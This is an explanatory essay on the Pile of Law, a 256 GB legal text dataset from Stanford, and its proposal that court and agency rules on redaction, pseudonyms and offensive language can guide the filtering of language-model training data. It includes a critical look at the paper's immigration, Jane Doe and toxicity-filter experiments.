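# The Pile of Law: a legal text dataset and its case for learning data filtering from the law

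## What the dataset contains and the argument for looking to law

The Pile of Law is a collection of about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text, including court opinions, lawsuit filings, contracts, statutes, regulations and hearing transcripts. Seven researchers at Stanford University (Peter Henderson, Mark Krass, Lucia Zheng, Neel Guha, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Daniel Ho) released it in July 2022. Their paper appeared later that year in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Henderson and Krass, the joint first authors, were each studying for a law degree and a doctorate at the time.

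*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass et al., 2022) proposes two uses for the collection. The more conventional one is training language models for legal work. The other, which takes up most of the paper, is helping developers decide what to leave out of training data in general. Whenever a court or agency publishes a document, someone has to decide whether to print a person's name or spell out an insult. Developers of language models face a similar decision about billions of web pages, and the paper suggests they could learn from courts and agencies, which have been making it for much longer.

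Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Chatbot models usually learn to predict the next word or word fragment. A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, learns to predict words that the training program has hidden in a passage, using the words on either side. Henderson and colleagues pretrained their own masked language model, PoL-BERT-Large, on a sample of the Pile of Law.

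A model can memorize unwanted material from its training data. *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives examples including Social Security numbers, criminal records and the association of Muslims with terrorism. The obvious remedy is filtering, which means removing or altering text before a model trains on it. Filtering is hard to do well because whether text should be removed often depends on context. For example, a racial epithet is the same string of characters in a threat as in a witness's account of that threat.

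### How developers filtered in 2022, and how they filter now

Henderson and colleagues compared five well-known pretraining efforts. None of them filtered for what the authors call potentially sensitive information, meaning information whose disclosure could violate a person's privacy interests. (The term is narrower than "identifying information". A lawyer's office address on a court brief identifies the lawyer, but it isn't sensitive.) All five removed duplicate text. On offensive content and general quality they differed a good deal:

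| Corpus or model | Offensive content | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| CCNet, a pipeline for cleaning web pages | No filter | No filter |
| C4, Google's cleaned web corpus | Word list | Minimum word counts, plus checks for debris such as curly brackets and "lorem ipsum" |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model | No filter | Classifier that favours text resembling curated sources |
| Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model | Google SafeSearch, a filter for web searches | Limits on length, symbols and repetition |
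| The Pile, an 800 GB corpus from the research group EleutherAI | Deletion of whole sources | Classifier that favours text resembling curated sources |

One of the deletions is worth knowing about here. According to the appendix of *The Pile* (2021), its creators considered the US Congressional Record, the official record of debates in Congress since 1800, and dropped it because they found so much extremely racist material in it. So a public record of lawmaking went out whole, good and bad together. (A later survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, has The Pile's creators filtering with an automatic profanity classifier instead. The corpus's own appendix fits the account in the table better.)

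Part of this practice has changed since 2022. Developers of large open corpora now commonly take some steps to remove personal information. For the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025) searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by their format and replaced them with markers. They also ran two toxicity classifiers over the text. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus (*Apertus*, 2025) replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and dropped the 5% of documents in each of nine languages that a classifier scored as most toxic. They also honoured websites' opt-outs from AI training, even for pages collected years earlier, which removed roughly 8% of their English text.

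Format-based redaction seems to work well for the patterns it targets. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a large multilingual web corpus, found replacement markers in 3.74% of sampled documents and a surviving email address in only 0.009%. But these methods catch only information with a fixed format. The kinds of detail that courts and agencies handle carefully, such as a child's name or the fact that someone applied for asylum, don't have one.

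Much less is known about commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to disclose neither their filtering code nor its results. Their table lists the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, as mentioning no filtering for harmful content. EleutherAI's post announcing *The Common Pile v0.1* complains that companies warn about dangerous capabilities without disclosing how they filter for them, so no best practice exists for an auditor to check against. *Pile of Law* described filtering as "ad hoc" in 2022, and the description still fits, at least for the choice of what to filter.

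### What is in the collection

The authors count 35 sources, all of them already public. Their table of contents gives two sizes for each source, in a ratio of about three to one, apparently the portion for training and the portion for validation. Adding the two figures together and grouping the sources by kind gives the following:

| Kind of text | Largest sources | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
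| Court and agency decisions, and filings | CourtListener opinions (79 GB), CourtListener filings (70 GB), veterans' appeals (18 GB) | 171 GB | 67% |
| Contracts | Atticus contracts (42 GB), EDGAR contracts (14 GB) | 56 GB | 22% |
| Laws and related documents | US state codes (9 GB), EU law (2 GB), US bills (2 GB) | 15 GB | 6% |
| Hearings, debates and discussion | Congressional hearings (8 GB), Supreme Court oral arguments (2 GB) | 11 GB | 4% |
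| Legal analyses | Inspector general reports (3 GB) | 3 GB | 1% |
| Study materials | Casebooks, bar exam outlines | 0.1 GB | under 0.1% |

CourtListener is a free online archive of US court records. Its opinions are judges' written reasons for their decisions. The filings are mostly documents from the parties, such as briefs and exhibits, and the authors added them to include argumentative language alongside the judges' authoritative voice. The veterans' appeals come from a board that hears cases from veterans whom the government has refused disability or other benefits. EDGAR, the database where US companies file documents with the securities regulator, supplies contracts, and the Atticus collection is another large body of them.

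These five sources come to about 222 GB, or 87% of the total. Everything else shares the remaining 34 GB, and some of it is tiny: the Federal Rules of Evidence take up less than a megabyte. (The table has a few rough edges. It has 34 rows, not 35, and the rows for Supreme Court filings and Supreme Court oral arguments show identical sizes and word counts, which looks like a copying slip. Neither makes much difference to the proportions.)

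Henderson and colleagues describe the collection as large and diverse enough to test whether a model can learn general legal skills by training across different areas of law. The sources do vary widely, from the world's constitutions to credit card agreements, the letters of the American founders and two legal-advice forums on Reddit. By volume, though, the collection is mostly American litigation and business contracts, so a model trained on each source in proportion to its size will learn mostly from those. A developer can correct for this by repeating the small sources. Kandpal and colleagues did so with the Common Pile, going through the smaller sources about six times in a trillion-token training run. Because the developer chooses how to weight the sources, the collection's size of 256 GB is a poor guide to how much statute or regulation a model has been trained on. The largest component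 was also not new to pretraining, since The Pile already included a similar set of CourtListener opinions.

For the filtering argument, the volume of data matters less than having sources that follow different rules. One of the paper's main privacy experiments uses about 2,200 published immigration decisions, which total 31 megabytes, or roughly 0.01% of the collection. These decisions are useful because some name the applicant and others don't.

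The collection is also overwhelmingly from the United States. Sources from elsewhere (Canadian appeal courts, the European Court of Human Rights, EU law, European Parliament debates, United Nations speeches, the world constitutions) make up about 1% of the text. The Pile of Law paper attributes this to licensing and to its authors' expertise being in US law. BAILII, the main online repository of British and Irish judgments, forbids users to store its search results or web copies of the judgments, so the dataset could not include it. Anything a model learns from this text about when to withhold a name will therefore come mostly from American practice.

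The authors checked the text for Social Security numbers and cut the Reddit posts heavily, dropping any with profanity and keeping only those with a well-rated answer, to avoid teaching models bad legal advice. Otherwise they left the text as they found it, partly because an automatic tool that masks names would ruin legal citations. A sentence about what Justice Warren wrote in *Brown*, for example, would lose the names of both the justice and the case. They also wanted the courts' own decisions about what to withhold to remain visible, since the rest of the argument depends on those decisions.

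### The argument

Henderson and colleagues do not set their case out as a numbered argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Filtering forces trade-offs between values, and developers settle those trade-offs ad hoc.
2. Courts, legislatures and agencies have weighed similar trade-offs through open deliberation, so their rules are a sensible minimum for developers to adopt.
3. Those rules leave traces in the legal text that courts and agencies publish.
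4. A model can learn the rules from the traces.
5. What the model learns carries over to other kinds of text.

Such a trace might be a set of initials where a name would normally stand. With enough decisions that use initials and enough that use names, researchers can try to train a classifier to predict which circumstances call for which. The usual measure of such a classifier is its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and runs from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of paragraphs flagged as needing initials that had them, and recall is the share of all paragraphs with initials that the classifier flagged. Because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, a classifier needs both to be high to score well. For example, precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.5 gives an F1 of only 0.64.

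The Pile of Law presents its experiments as demonstrations, and its authors expect the learned filters to need more work before anyone applies them far outside legal text. Stanford HAI reported that the team's next question was whether a model could learn to hide the names of asylum seekers in a dataset covering the whole internet.

The claims about traces and learning depend on the experimental results, but readers can assess the first two premises without running any experiments.

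Filtering clearly involves trade-offs. On privacy, The Pile of Law cites the US Census Bureau, which began adding random noise to its statistics to protect individuals and, according to the paper, thereby introduced errors into the drawing of congressional districts. Stranisci and Hardmeier provide newer evidence on filtering for harmful content. They took samples of English web pages, identified the people mentioned, and applied seven filters that developers have used. They conclude that filtering affects women most, but their figures are more mixed than that. A common list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while a quality filter that keeps pages resembling a reference set of web text removed about 33% and 45% respectively. I think the safer reading is that every filter reduces mentions of some group, and which group depends on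 the filter a developer chooses.

The claim that public rules make a sensible minimum needs more defence. Henderson and colleagues defend it on the grounds that, in many cases, judges, legislators and policymakers debated the rules in settings open to public scrutiny, which is not true of a list of banned words. *Law Informs Code* (2022) makes a bolder version of this argument, treating law as an expression of what humans want that AI developers can build on because democratic governments produced it.

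*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) broadly supports using law as a guide for AI, but it lists several worries as open questions: legal rules may be too lenient or too strict, people contest what they mean, and some laws are unjust or oppressive. Henderson and colleagues note similar problems in their own dataset. Some opinions rely on precedents from eras of legal discrimination, some state codes still contain archaic provisions in language most readers would now find offensive, and US courts apply their standards for secrecy inconsistently. They consider legal rules neither "optimal nor monolithic", but say developers can still learn from them "at minimum".

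That reply works well where the law protects people too little, because a developer who treats a legal rule as a minimum can always remove more. It works less well where a law requires the removal of something that ought to stay. The Pile of Law reduces that risk by suggesting the rules of US courts as the minimum, on the grounds that the US system favours openness most and so requires the least removal.

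A harder problem is that courts and developers publish for different reasons. A court names the parties to a lawsuit partly so that the public can monitor the court. Someone training a chatbot has no comparable reason to keep the names, so a balance that was right for the court record could be wrong for a training corpus. Treating the court's rule as a minimum allows developers to filter more, but it gives no guidance on how much more.

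The rules also differ in where they come from, and some are not laws. The Pile of Law lists the norms behind each of its sources. The Department of Labor keeps claimants' names out of its online compensation decisions as a matter of policy, and says that no law requires this. For the Atticus contracts, the paper lists only the professional norms of the lawyers who drafted them, and for the Reddit forums, only the moderators' rules. These norms may be good, but legislators and judges did not deliberate over them in public, and contracts alone make up more than a fifth of the text.

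A developer who looks to the law must also choose whose law to follow. US courts normally publish the names of criminal defendants, which The Pile of Law acknowledges would break German privacy rules. It recommends starting from the jurisdiction whose trade-offs match the developer's own values. The developer therefore still has to make part of the original decision, choosing between openness and privacy, before picking a jurisdiction. But the law provides worked-out options with written reasons, and outsiders can check whether a corpus follows the rules its developer claims to follow.

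## Privacy: what courts withhold and whether a model can learn it

A court can protect someone's privacy by redacting a detail such as a birth date, replacing the person's name with initials or a stand-in such as Jane Doe (pseudonymity), or withholding the record from the public (sealing). A document can therefore omit some potentially sensitive information but include the rest. For example, a judgment may give a litigant's name and the facts of the dispute but not the date of birth.

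Henderson and colleagues compared how four countries handled these decisions as of 2022:

| Publisher | Litigants' names in civil cases | Criminal records | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Public, with rare exceptions | Public, and virtually never sealed | Criminal records confidential; names partly redacted in civil records |
| US agencies | Mostly omitted | Not applicable | No explicit ban on disclosure, but more protection in practice |
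| German courts | Omitted | Most expunged automatically after a set time | No public access to criminal records |
| Chinese courts | Public, except in certain classes of case | Public | Criminal records exempt from disclosure |
| Canadian courts | Public, with rare exceptions | Public, but open to sealing after a period of good behaviour | Criminal records always confidential |

All four countries protect minors' privacy, although some US states make juvenile criminal records public. None normally allows birth dates, financial account numbers or identity numbers to be published. The countries differ on ordinary litigants' names and old convictions. German courts have fined people for publicizing a conviction after it was expunged, whereas a US federal conviction almost always stays on the public record.

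Henderson and colleagues advise taking the US court rules as a minimum, which means removing birth dates, account and identity numbers, and minors' names from any training text, then deciding about the rest in context. They regard these baseline rules as bright lines that apply directly to text corpora. That seems right for account numbers, but less so for the others. A program can't redact minors' names without first identifying which names belong to minors, and many web pages don't give ages. A ban on birth dates makes sense in court filings, but a developer who applied it literally to an encyclopedia would delete Abraham Lincoln's birth date.

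The federal ban on birth dates in court filings applies even when the date is already public elsewhere. "Pile of Law" infers from this that developers may need to sanitize even public web pages.

Other decisions depend on context. US courts generally allow pseudonyms for people who allege a sexual assault, and the board that hears veterans' appeals releases its rulings under pseudonyms. A list of words to delete could not reproduce these decisions, so the paper tests whether a model can learn them from examples.

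### The immigration experiment

The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews US immigration decisions and publishes some of its own as precedents. When the Board withholds an applicant's name, it uses initials instead, as in the title "Matter of A-B-C-".

Henderson and colleagues split the decisions into paragraphs and masked every reference to the applicant, including words such as "respondent". They labeled all the paragraphs in a decision "pseudonym" or "no pseudonym" based on whether its header contained initials. They trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to predict the label from a single masked paragraph. It reached an F1 of about 80% on held-out validation paragraphs.

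Stanford HAI reported this as 80% accuracy, which would be a much weaker result. Accuracy is the share of all paragraphs that the classifier labels correctly, and it can be high just because one label is rare. The model page for *bert_uncased_L-4_H-512_A-8-finetuned-eoir_privacy*, a four-layer BERT that an outside user trained on the same data, gives an accuracy of 91.75% but an F1 of 80.9%. If that F1 is for the pseudonym label, as is usual, the two figures imply that about 18% to 26% of the test paragraphs came from pseudonymous cases. A program that always answered "no pseudonym" would then have an accuracy of 74% to 82% and an F1 of zero.

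So the classifier learned something, but it's hard to tell how much, because each label belongs to a whole case and a case supplies many paragraphs. Pile of Law's *Dataset Card for eoir_privacy* reports a split of 75% training data and 25% validation data, but doesn't specify whether all of a case's paragraphs are in the same split.

If paragraphs from the same case were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could score well by recognizing cases. After training on most of a decision about a family's flight from a gang, it would easily classify the remaining paragraphs, and the 80% would overstate how well it handles a new case. One hint that this matters is that *Pile of Law* excludes terms that appeared in only one case from its list of the 100 most indicative of pseudonymity, presumably because some indicative terms did. Such terms help a classifier recognize a case it has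 trained on but are little use on a new one. The dataset's loading script, *eoir_privacy*, includes a name field for each paragraph, so another researcher could probably check for overlap and retrain with whole cases held out.

Henderson and colleagues tested what the classifier responds to using short biographies from an unrelated dataset, Bias in Bios, with names and pronouns removed. They added an opening sentence to each in which the person was an asylum seeker or refugee, had experienced torture, had committed a non-violent crime, or had committed a violent crime. The classifier was more likely to recommend pseudonymity when the sentence was about asylum or torture, and less likely when it was about a crime.

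This result fits the federal regulation on the subject, 8 CFR 208.6. Paragraph (a) restricts disclosure of information related to asylum claims or to the Convention Against Torture, and paragraph (d) permits disclosure where a criminal proceeding is involved. But a classifier that had only learned to associate the word "asylum" with initials would produce the same result. Testing the classifier on a biography of a lawyer who represents asylum seekers would help separate the two explanations, since the lawyer doesn't need a pseudonym. The paper reports no such test.

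The Pile of Law's list of indicative terms is messier than the biography result. The method first accounts for what the year of the decision can predict, because the Board's privacy practice had shifted over time, and then looks for words that explain the remainder. The authors grouped the terms by hand, and the main groups were asylum, mental competency to stand trial, immigration status and, perhaps surprisingly, signs of a criminal proceeding. Many of the other terms were general legal language, which the authors take as a sign of remaining confounding. The classifier had no control for the year, so it may partly have learned to date paragraphs by the statutes and precedents they cite.

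### Jane Doe and the doctors

The second experiment tested models without training them on the task. People suing in US courts can ask to appear under a pseudonym such as Jane Doe, and judges consider factors such as whether the subject is sensitive and highly personal and whether minors are involved. Henderson and colleagues collected about 500 paragraphs from court opinions that use "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". For each sentence, they made 100 alternatives by replacing the pseudonym with names drawn at random according to their frequency in the 1990 census. They then compared the scores that their own PoL-BERT-Large and standard BERT-large gave to each version.

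To score a sentence S, a program hides one word (or word fragment) at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden words:

score(S) = log P(word 1 | the rest of S) + log P(word 2 | the rest of S) + …

Jane Doe score = score(S with "Jane Doe") − score(S with a random name)

In an invented example, PoL-BERT-Large scores "Jane Doe sued the school" at −12 and "Mary Hill sued the school" at −17, so its Jane Doe score is the difference, 5. If standard BERT gives −15 and −17, its Jane Doe score is 2, and the legal model has an advantage of 3. The advantage on the real paragraphs was roughly the same. If the logarithms are natural, as is standard, a 3-point advantage means the legal model's preference for Jane Doe, expressed as a ratio of probabilities, was about 20 times as strong as standard BERT's.

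Part of this is a general preference for "Jane Doe", since PoL-BERT-Large also favours the name slightly more than standard BERT does in the biographies, which don't use pseudonyms. The authors report that its advantage persists after they allow for that. But biographies are a weak control because they aren't legal documents, and the model may have learned only that "Jane Doe" is common in court opinions. A better comparison would use opinions from ordinary lawsuits, such as contract disputes, where the parties are named.

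The third case study compares two agencies that assess the extent of people's disabilities: the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Department of Labor's compensation appeals board. It involves no model training. Henderson and colleagues ran software over the agencies' decisions to find details that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects in medical records, although HIPAA binds neither agency. The software flagged dates in 99% of the decisions and the names of medical facilities in nearly all of them, so a developer who applied HIPAA's rules would have to alter almost every document. It flagged a physician's name in about 26% of the Labor Department's decisions but only 0.36% of the veterans' decisions.

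The Pile of Law attributes the gap to accountability. It says fraud by physicians is more common in workers' compensation, so the public has more interest in knowing who the doctors are, while the veterans' board relies on the Department of Veterans Affairs' own physicians. That may be right, but a federal regulation quoted in the paper's appendix offers a simpler explanation, since under it the veterans' board redacts all personal identifiers before publication. We can't determine from the numbers which explanation is correct.

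All three case studies give good support to the premise that legal rules leave traces in published text. Whether a model can learn the rules from those traces is less certain. The immigration classifier learned which subjects tend to go with initials, which for asylum is close to the rule itself, but the Jane Doe result could reflect the type of document. There is very little evidence that the learning carries over to other text. The biographies are the only non-legal text in these experiments, and nobody had decided which of them ought to use a pseudonym, so the classifier's responses to them could be observed but not scored as right or wrong. The paper describes the learned filters as "somewhat robust" outside their original setting.

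### Open courts and practical obscurity

Even if a model learned the courts' rules perfectly, those rules might be wrong for training data. Open court records let the public monitor the courts, and they have often done little harm to privacy because few people consult any particular file. A chatbot that has memorized a file could repeat its contents to anyone who asks, including the landlord or employer of a person named in it.

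American law has recognized a similar difference since at least the Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS journalist and a press organization had asked the FBI for the criminal record, or rap sheet, of a man named Charles Medico. They wanted only matters of public record, in which they argued Medico had almost no privacy interest. The Court disagreed. Although each arrest or conviction might be on file in some courthouse, the Court saw "a vast difference" between records that take a diligent search to find and a computerized summary in one place. It held that a private citizen's interest in keeping a rap sheet in "practical obscurity" is at its highest, while the public interest in releasing it is at its lowest because it reveals little about the government's own conduct.

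The case concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release, so the ruling doesn't forbid companies from compiling public records. The Court noted that the Constitution bars states from punishing someone for publishing a deceased rape victim's name obtained from public records. A language model is also a much less reliable source than a rap sheet. But the reasoning about compilation applies naturally to pretraining, which gathers scattered documents into one system that anyone can question.

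Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, introduced in 2004, gives a more general version of the objection. *IDP-Bench* (2026) describes it as judging privacy by whether a flow of information fits the social norms of its context. The relevant features include who shares the information, with whom, for what purpose and on what terms. When a conviction passes from a court record into a chatbot's answer, the recipient and the purpose both change, so the court's decision to publish doesn't settle whether the answer is appropriate. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) adds that laws don't always reflect social or moral norms.

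Courts work under a strong presumption of openness, and model developers do not. If a court withholds a name despite that presumption, a developer has even more reason to withhold it. A court's decision to print a name is much weaker evidence that a developer should include it. A filter trained on court decisions would therefore deserve more trust when it recommends removal than when it doesn't. Criminal records are a difficult case because the immigration classifier was less likely to recommend pseudonyms for people who had committed crimes, in line with US practice, yet Stanford HAI lists criminal records among the things a model shouldn't disclose.

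Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that neither removing private information from text nor differential privacy (limiting how much any one record can influence the model, usually by adding noise) can guarantee a meaningful kind of privacy, because privacy is a social norm and depends on context. They conclude that developers should train on text that people explicitly produced for public use. A judge's opinion seems to meet that standard, but a litigant's medical history inside it is a harder case because the litigant didn't produce it for the public.

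Henderson and colleagues reply that parties to federal lawsuits have ample notice that their names and case details will become public, and can challenge decisions about anonymity. That answers the objection better for someone who chose to sue than for a defendant, a victim or a relative. They also advise developers to choose a jurisdiction by its values, which would lead those who want stronger protection to rules like Germany's. They accept that the dataset may make information about high-risk groups easier to find, but don't think harm is obvious, given the benefits of better access to legal information.

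### Personal data in the dataset itself

Henderson and colleagues seem to have recognized the value of obscurity. They tried to keep search engines from indexing the dataset, as CourtListener does with its own archive. They also used Microsoft's Presidio software to check again for Social Security numbers, which CourtListener already filters out when courts have missed them.

Someone who wants a document removed must first ask its original publisher, then notify the authors, who will update their copy to match. If the publisher leaves especially harmful material up, the authors will consider the request themselves. Going through the publisher keeps the dataset consistent with the official record, but it makes the affected person do most of the work. Removal also doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded or models they have trained.

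The authors left other personal information in place partly because removing it could damage case citations, and partly because some sources ask anyone who reproduces their material to take care that it is accurate. They acknowledge that a reader might deduce a litigant's identity from the details of a pseudonymous case, but answer that such litigants have exactly the protection the law entitles them to. That answer is sufficient only if the legal rule is also the right one for a training corpus.

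### Later tests of privacy norms

Most tests since 2022 have instead measured whether a model respects privacy norms while answering questions or carrying out tasks. Some take their norms from law, including two benchmarks described in *MPCI-Bench* (2026), GoldCoin and PrivaCI-Bench, which draw on HIPAA, the EU's data protection regulation and the US law on children's online privacy. PrivaCI-Bench is closer to the Pile of Law because, according to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), it takes information flows from real court decisions and uses the courts' rulings as the correct answers.

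Studies so far suggest that models can't be relied on to keep information private. *IDP-Bench* cites a 2024 study, PrivacyLens, in which leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions and often behaved differently as agents than when answering questions directly. *Privacy Conductor* cites evidence that larger models and deeper reasoning don't solve the problem for business agents working from retrieved documents, although training models to reason about contextual integrity does reduce inappropriate disclosure. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model stop following contextual privacy norms. Its tests include the 493 PrivacyLens scenarios, some of which derive from US health and financial privacy laws.

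Leaks by agents are limited evidence against the Pile of Law's proposal, because a filter only has to judge text correctly, without acting on that judgment in the middle of another task. *Privacy Conductor* also notes that small variations in a test can change models' judgments of privacy norms. This weakness is more relevant to the proposal, because a filter that has it would treat similar web pages differently.

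Learned privacy filters now exist as products. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for one, Privacy Filter, in April. OpenAI describes it as a context-aware model that detects and masks personal information, trained to apply a fixed set of privacy labels. Applying those labels is a different task from deciding whose circumstances call for a pseudonym, as the immigration board does.

None of this work trains a filter on courts' decisions and then tests it on ordinary web pages, so it doesn't support the claim that the rules carry over. Learning the rules from their traces in decisions may also matter less than it did in 2022. *Privacy Conductor* mentions the Privacy Checklist project, which used language models to build a checklist covering HIPAA's regulations for detecting violations. A developer could try the same with 8 CFR 208.6 and use the immigration decisions to check whether the model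 applies the regulation as the Board does.

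## Toxicity: how courts treat offensive language and how filters score it

Henderson and colleagues found that researchers disagree about what makes text toxic. A narrow definition covers intentional insults, such as threats and attacks on someone's identity. A broader one adds prejudice that a speaker expresses subtly or without realizing it, as in the question "But where are you from, originally?" Other researchers count any profanity as toxic, whatever the speaker meant.

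Suppose a judge in a discrimination case writes that the plaintiff's supervisor called her a slur, and spells out the word. The judge's sentence is toxic under a definition based on profanity but not under one based on intent, because the judge only mentioned the slur that the supervisor used.

Popular filters don't follow one definition consistently either. Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, became the standard research tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the people labelling its training data could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. According to the documentation for Detoxify, an open-source alternative, profanity will score as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent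 of the author".

### What lawyers and judges may write

Professional rules in the US, Canada and the UK prohibit overtly biased speech by lawyers and judges. Disciplinary bodies routinely sanction those who use racist epithets, mostly for remarks made aloud or off the bench. The opposing side has a strong reason to complain about a slur in a written filing.

The rules allow quotation, and judges commonly spell out profane words from the evidence. This can make an opinion more accurate or persuasive, though legal scholars disagree about whether spelling out racial epithets is justified.

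The rules largely do not cover implicit bias. Some lawyers even think they have a professional duty to use stereotypes that help a client, for example in an asylum claim or when defending someone accused of sexual assault. A developer who followed the courts' standard would therefore remove direct uses of epithets but keep a lot of text that broader definitions count as toxic.

Henderson and colleagues recommend that standard as a minimum but acknowledge that current filters aren't precise enough to apply it. A word list, for example, would also delete the judge's sentence about the supervisor. They infer from the professional rules that epithets in their dataset mostly appear in quotations or historical documents. This is plausible for modern court opinions, though they didn't count how many do. The inference is weaker for congressional hearings, because elected officials don't answer to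 the same rules. They cleaned their own Reddit data with profanity-check, an open-source profanity classifier, which would probably also remove a post quoting a landlord's abusive message.

### Four filters on Supreme Court opinions

The authors also ran Profanity-check on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions, along with Perspective, Detoxify and ToxiGen. ToxiGen is a classifier trained on machine-generated statements to detect both implicit and open hate speech.

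They measured how far the filters agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two filters each flag 50 of 1,000 sentences and have only 10 of those in common. They disagree on 80 of the 90 sentences that at least one of them flags, but they agree on the other 10 and on the 910 that neither flags, so observed agreement is 0.92. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of the sentences. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

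On the Supreme Court sentences, kappa was very low for the early decades and rose over time. The Pile of Law presents this as evidence that the filters struggle with old-fashioned language. Part of the rise could be an artefact, because kappa tends to be lower when flagged sentences are rare, even if the filters are just as accurate.

Between 1950 and 1970, the share of sentences in civil rights cases that filters rated more than 50% likely to be toxic jumped, and unfamiliar language doesn't explain the increase. The Court was dismantling legal segregation then, and Henderson and colleagues think its opinions were probably quoting racist laws before striking them down. They didn't check how many of the flagged sentences were quotations, though. Some filters also give high scores to sentences that merely name a group. Hartmann and colleagues recount that an early version of Perspective scored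 "I am a gay man" as toxic. A filter could similarly flag opinions about race that don't quote anything offensive.

The paper illustrates the problem with three quotations. *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), which struck down an Ohio city's obstacle to fair-housing laws, contains the sentence "The majority needs no protection against discrimination." The passage from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) describes the criminal penalty for interracial marriage that the Court was about to overturn. The passage from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) gives the Court's own view that free Black people descended from slaves were not citizens.

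| Quotation | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Henderson and colleagues warn that filtering could easily delete *Hunter* and *Loving* and leave *Dred Scott* in. Whether it does depends on the filter and on the cut-off above which a developer deletes text:

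| Filter | Deleted at a cut-off of 0.50 | Deleted at a cut-off of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| profanity-check | *Loving* | None |
| Perspective | *Loving*, with *Dred Scott* on the line | None |
| Detoxify | *Loving* | *Loving* |
| ToxiGen | All three | *Hunter* and *Loving* |

Only ToxiGen produces the full result, and only with a cut-off between 0.54 and 0.81. Regardless of the cut-off, all four filters rate the *Loving* passage as more toxic than the *Dred Scott* one, which is backwards under any definition of toxicity that considers intent.

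Cut-offs vary widely. A comparison in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making models less toxic, filters training text with Detoxify at a cut-off of 0.25, which would remove the quotations from both *Dred Scott* and *Loving*. Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as a typical cut-off for Perspective, which would keep all three quotations.

These quotations are illustrations chosen to make a point, not a representative sample. They also don't establish what would happen to a whole opinion, since that depends on how a developer combines the scores of its sentences. The figure for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, is more informative. The 97.5th percentile of Perspective's scores for its sentences was 0.535, so a cut-off of 0.50 would remove at least one sentence in 40, and a cut-off of 0.55 would remove at most one in 40. A developer who deleted any document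 containing a flagged sentence would lose *Brown* at the 0.50 cut-off.

The Perspective part of the study cannot be repeated after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Jigsaw has also retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which rescoring a standard set of prompts with a later version roughly halved the number labelled toxic.

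### The effect of surrounding text

Pile of Law also tested whether context changes a filter's scores. It took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen scored highest, added up to two sentences from the same document on each side, and scored the longer passages. The scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points on average.

Some of that fall in scores could be correct, if the added text showed that a sentence was a quotation. But the appendix includes a passage from Justice Harlan's 1896 dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in which he, speaking for himself, describes Chinese people as a race so different that they may not become citizens. The toxic sentence scored 0.78 alone and 0.03 with the surrounding text, so a developer who scored whole passages with ToxiGen would keep the passage.

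But the average probably exaggerates the problem, because ToxiGen was used both to select the sentences and to rescore them. A classifier's score depends partly on quirks of wording, and these quirks will have raised many of the 5,000 highest scores. Almost any change to the text disturbs the quirks, and a score near the top has little room to rise, so many scores would fall even if the added sentences were irrelevant. Another example in the appendix seems to fit this explanation. A sentence in a passage about government aid to religious schools received a mistaken score of 0.77, while the whole passage scored 0.01.

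A better test would start with sentences that people had labelled as toxic uses, mentions or harmless text. Researchers would score each sentence alone, then with its real neighbours, then with the same amount of neutral text from an unrelated case. If the unrelated text lowered scores as much as the real neighbours did, the added length would explain the drop. If the real neighbours lowered the scores of mentions but not those of uses, the filter would be using context properly.

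Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from its documentation. An insult after that point in a long post would have had no effect on the score.

### Can a model learn the courts' rule?

Stanford HAI quotes Henderson as saying the lesson from these results is to "think more carefully before you take a filter off the shelf". The study supports that advice well, but it doesn't test the premise that a model can learn legal rules from the traces they leave in text. The researchers only ran existing filters on court opinions here, whereas they trained a classifier in the immigration experiment.

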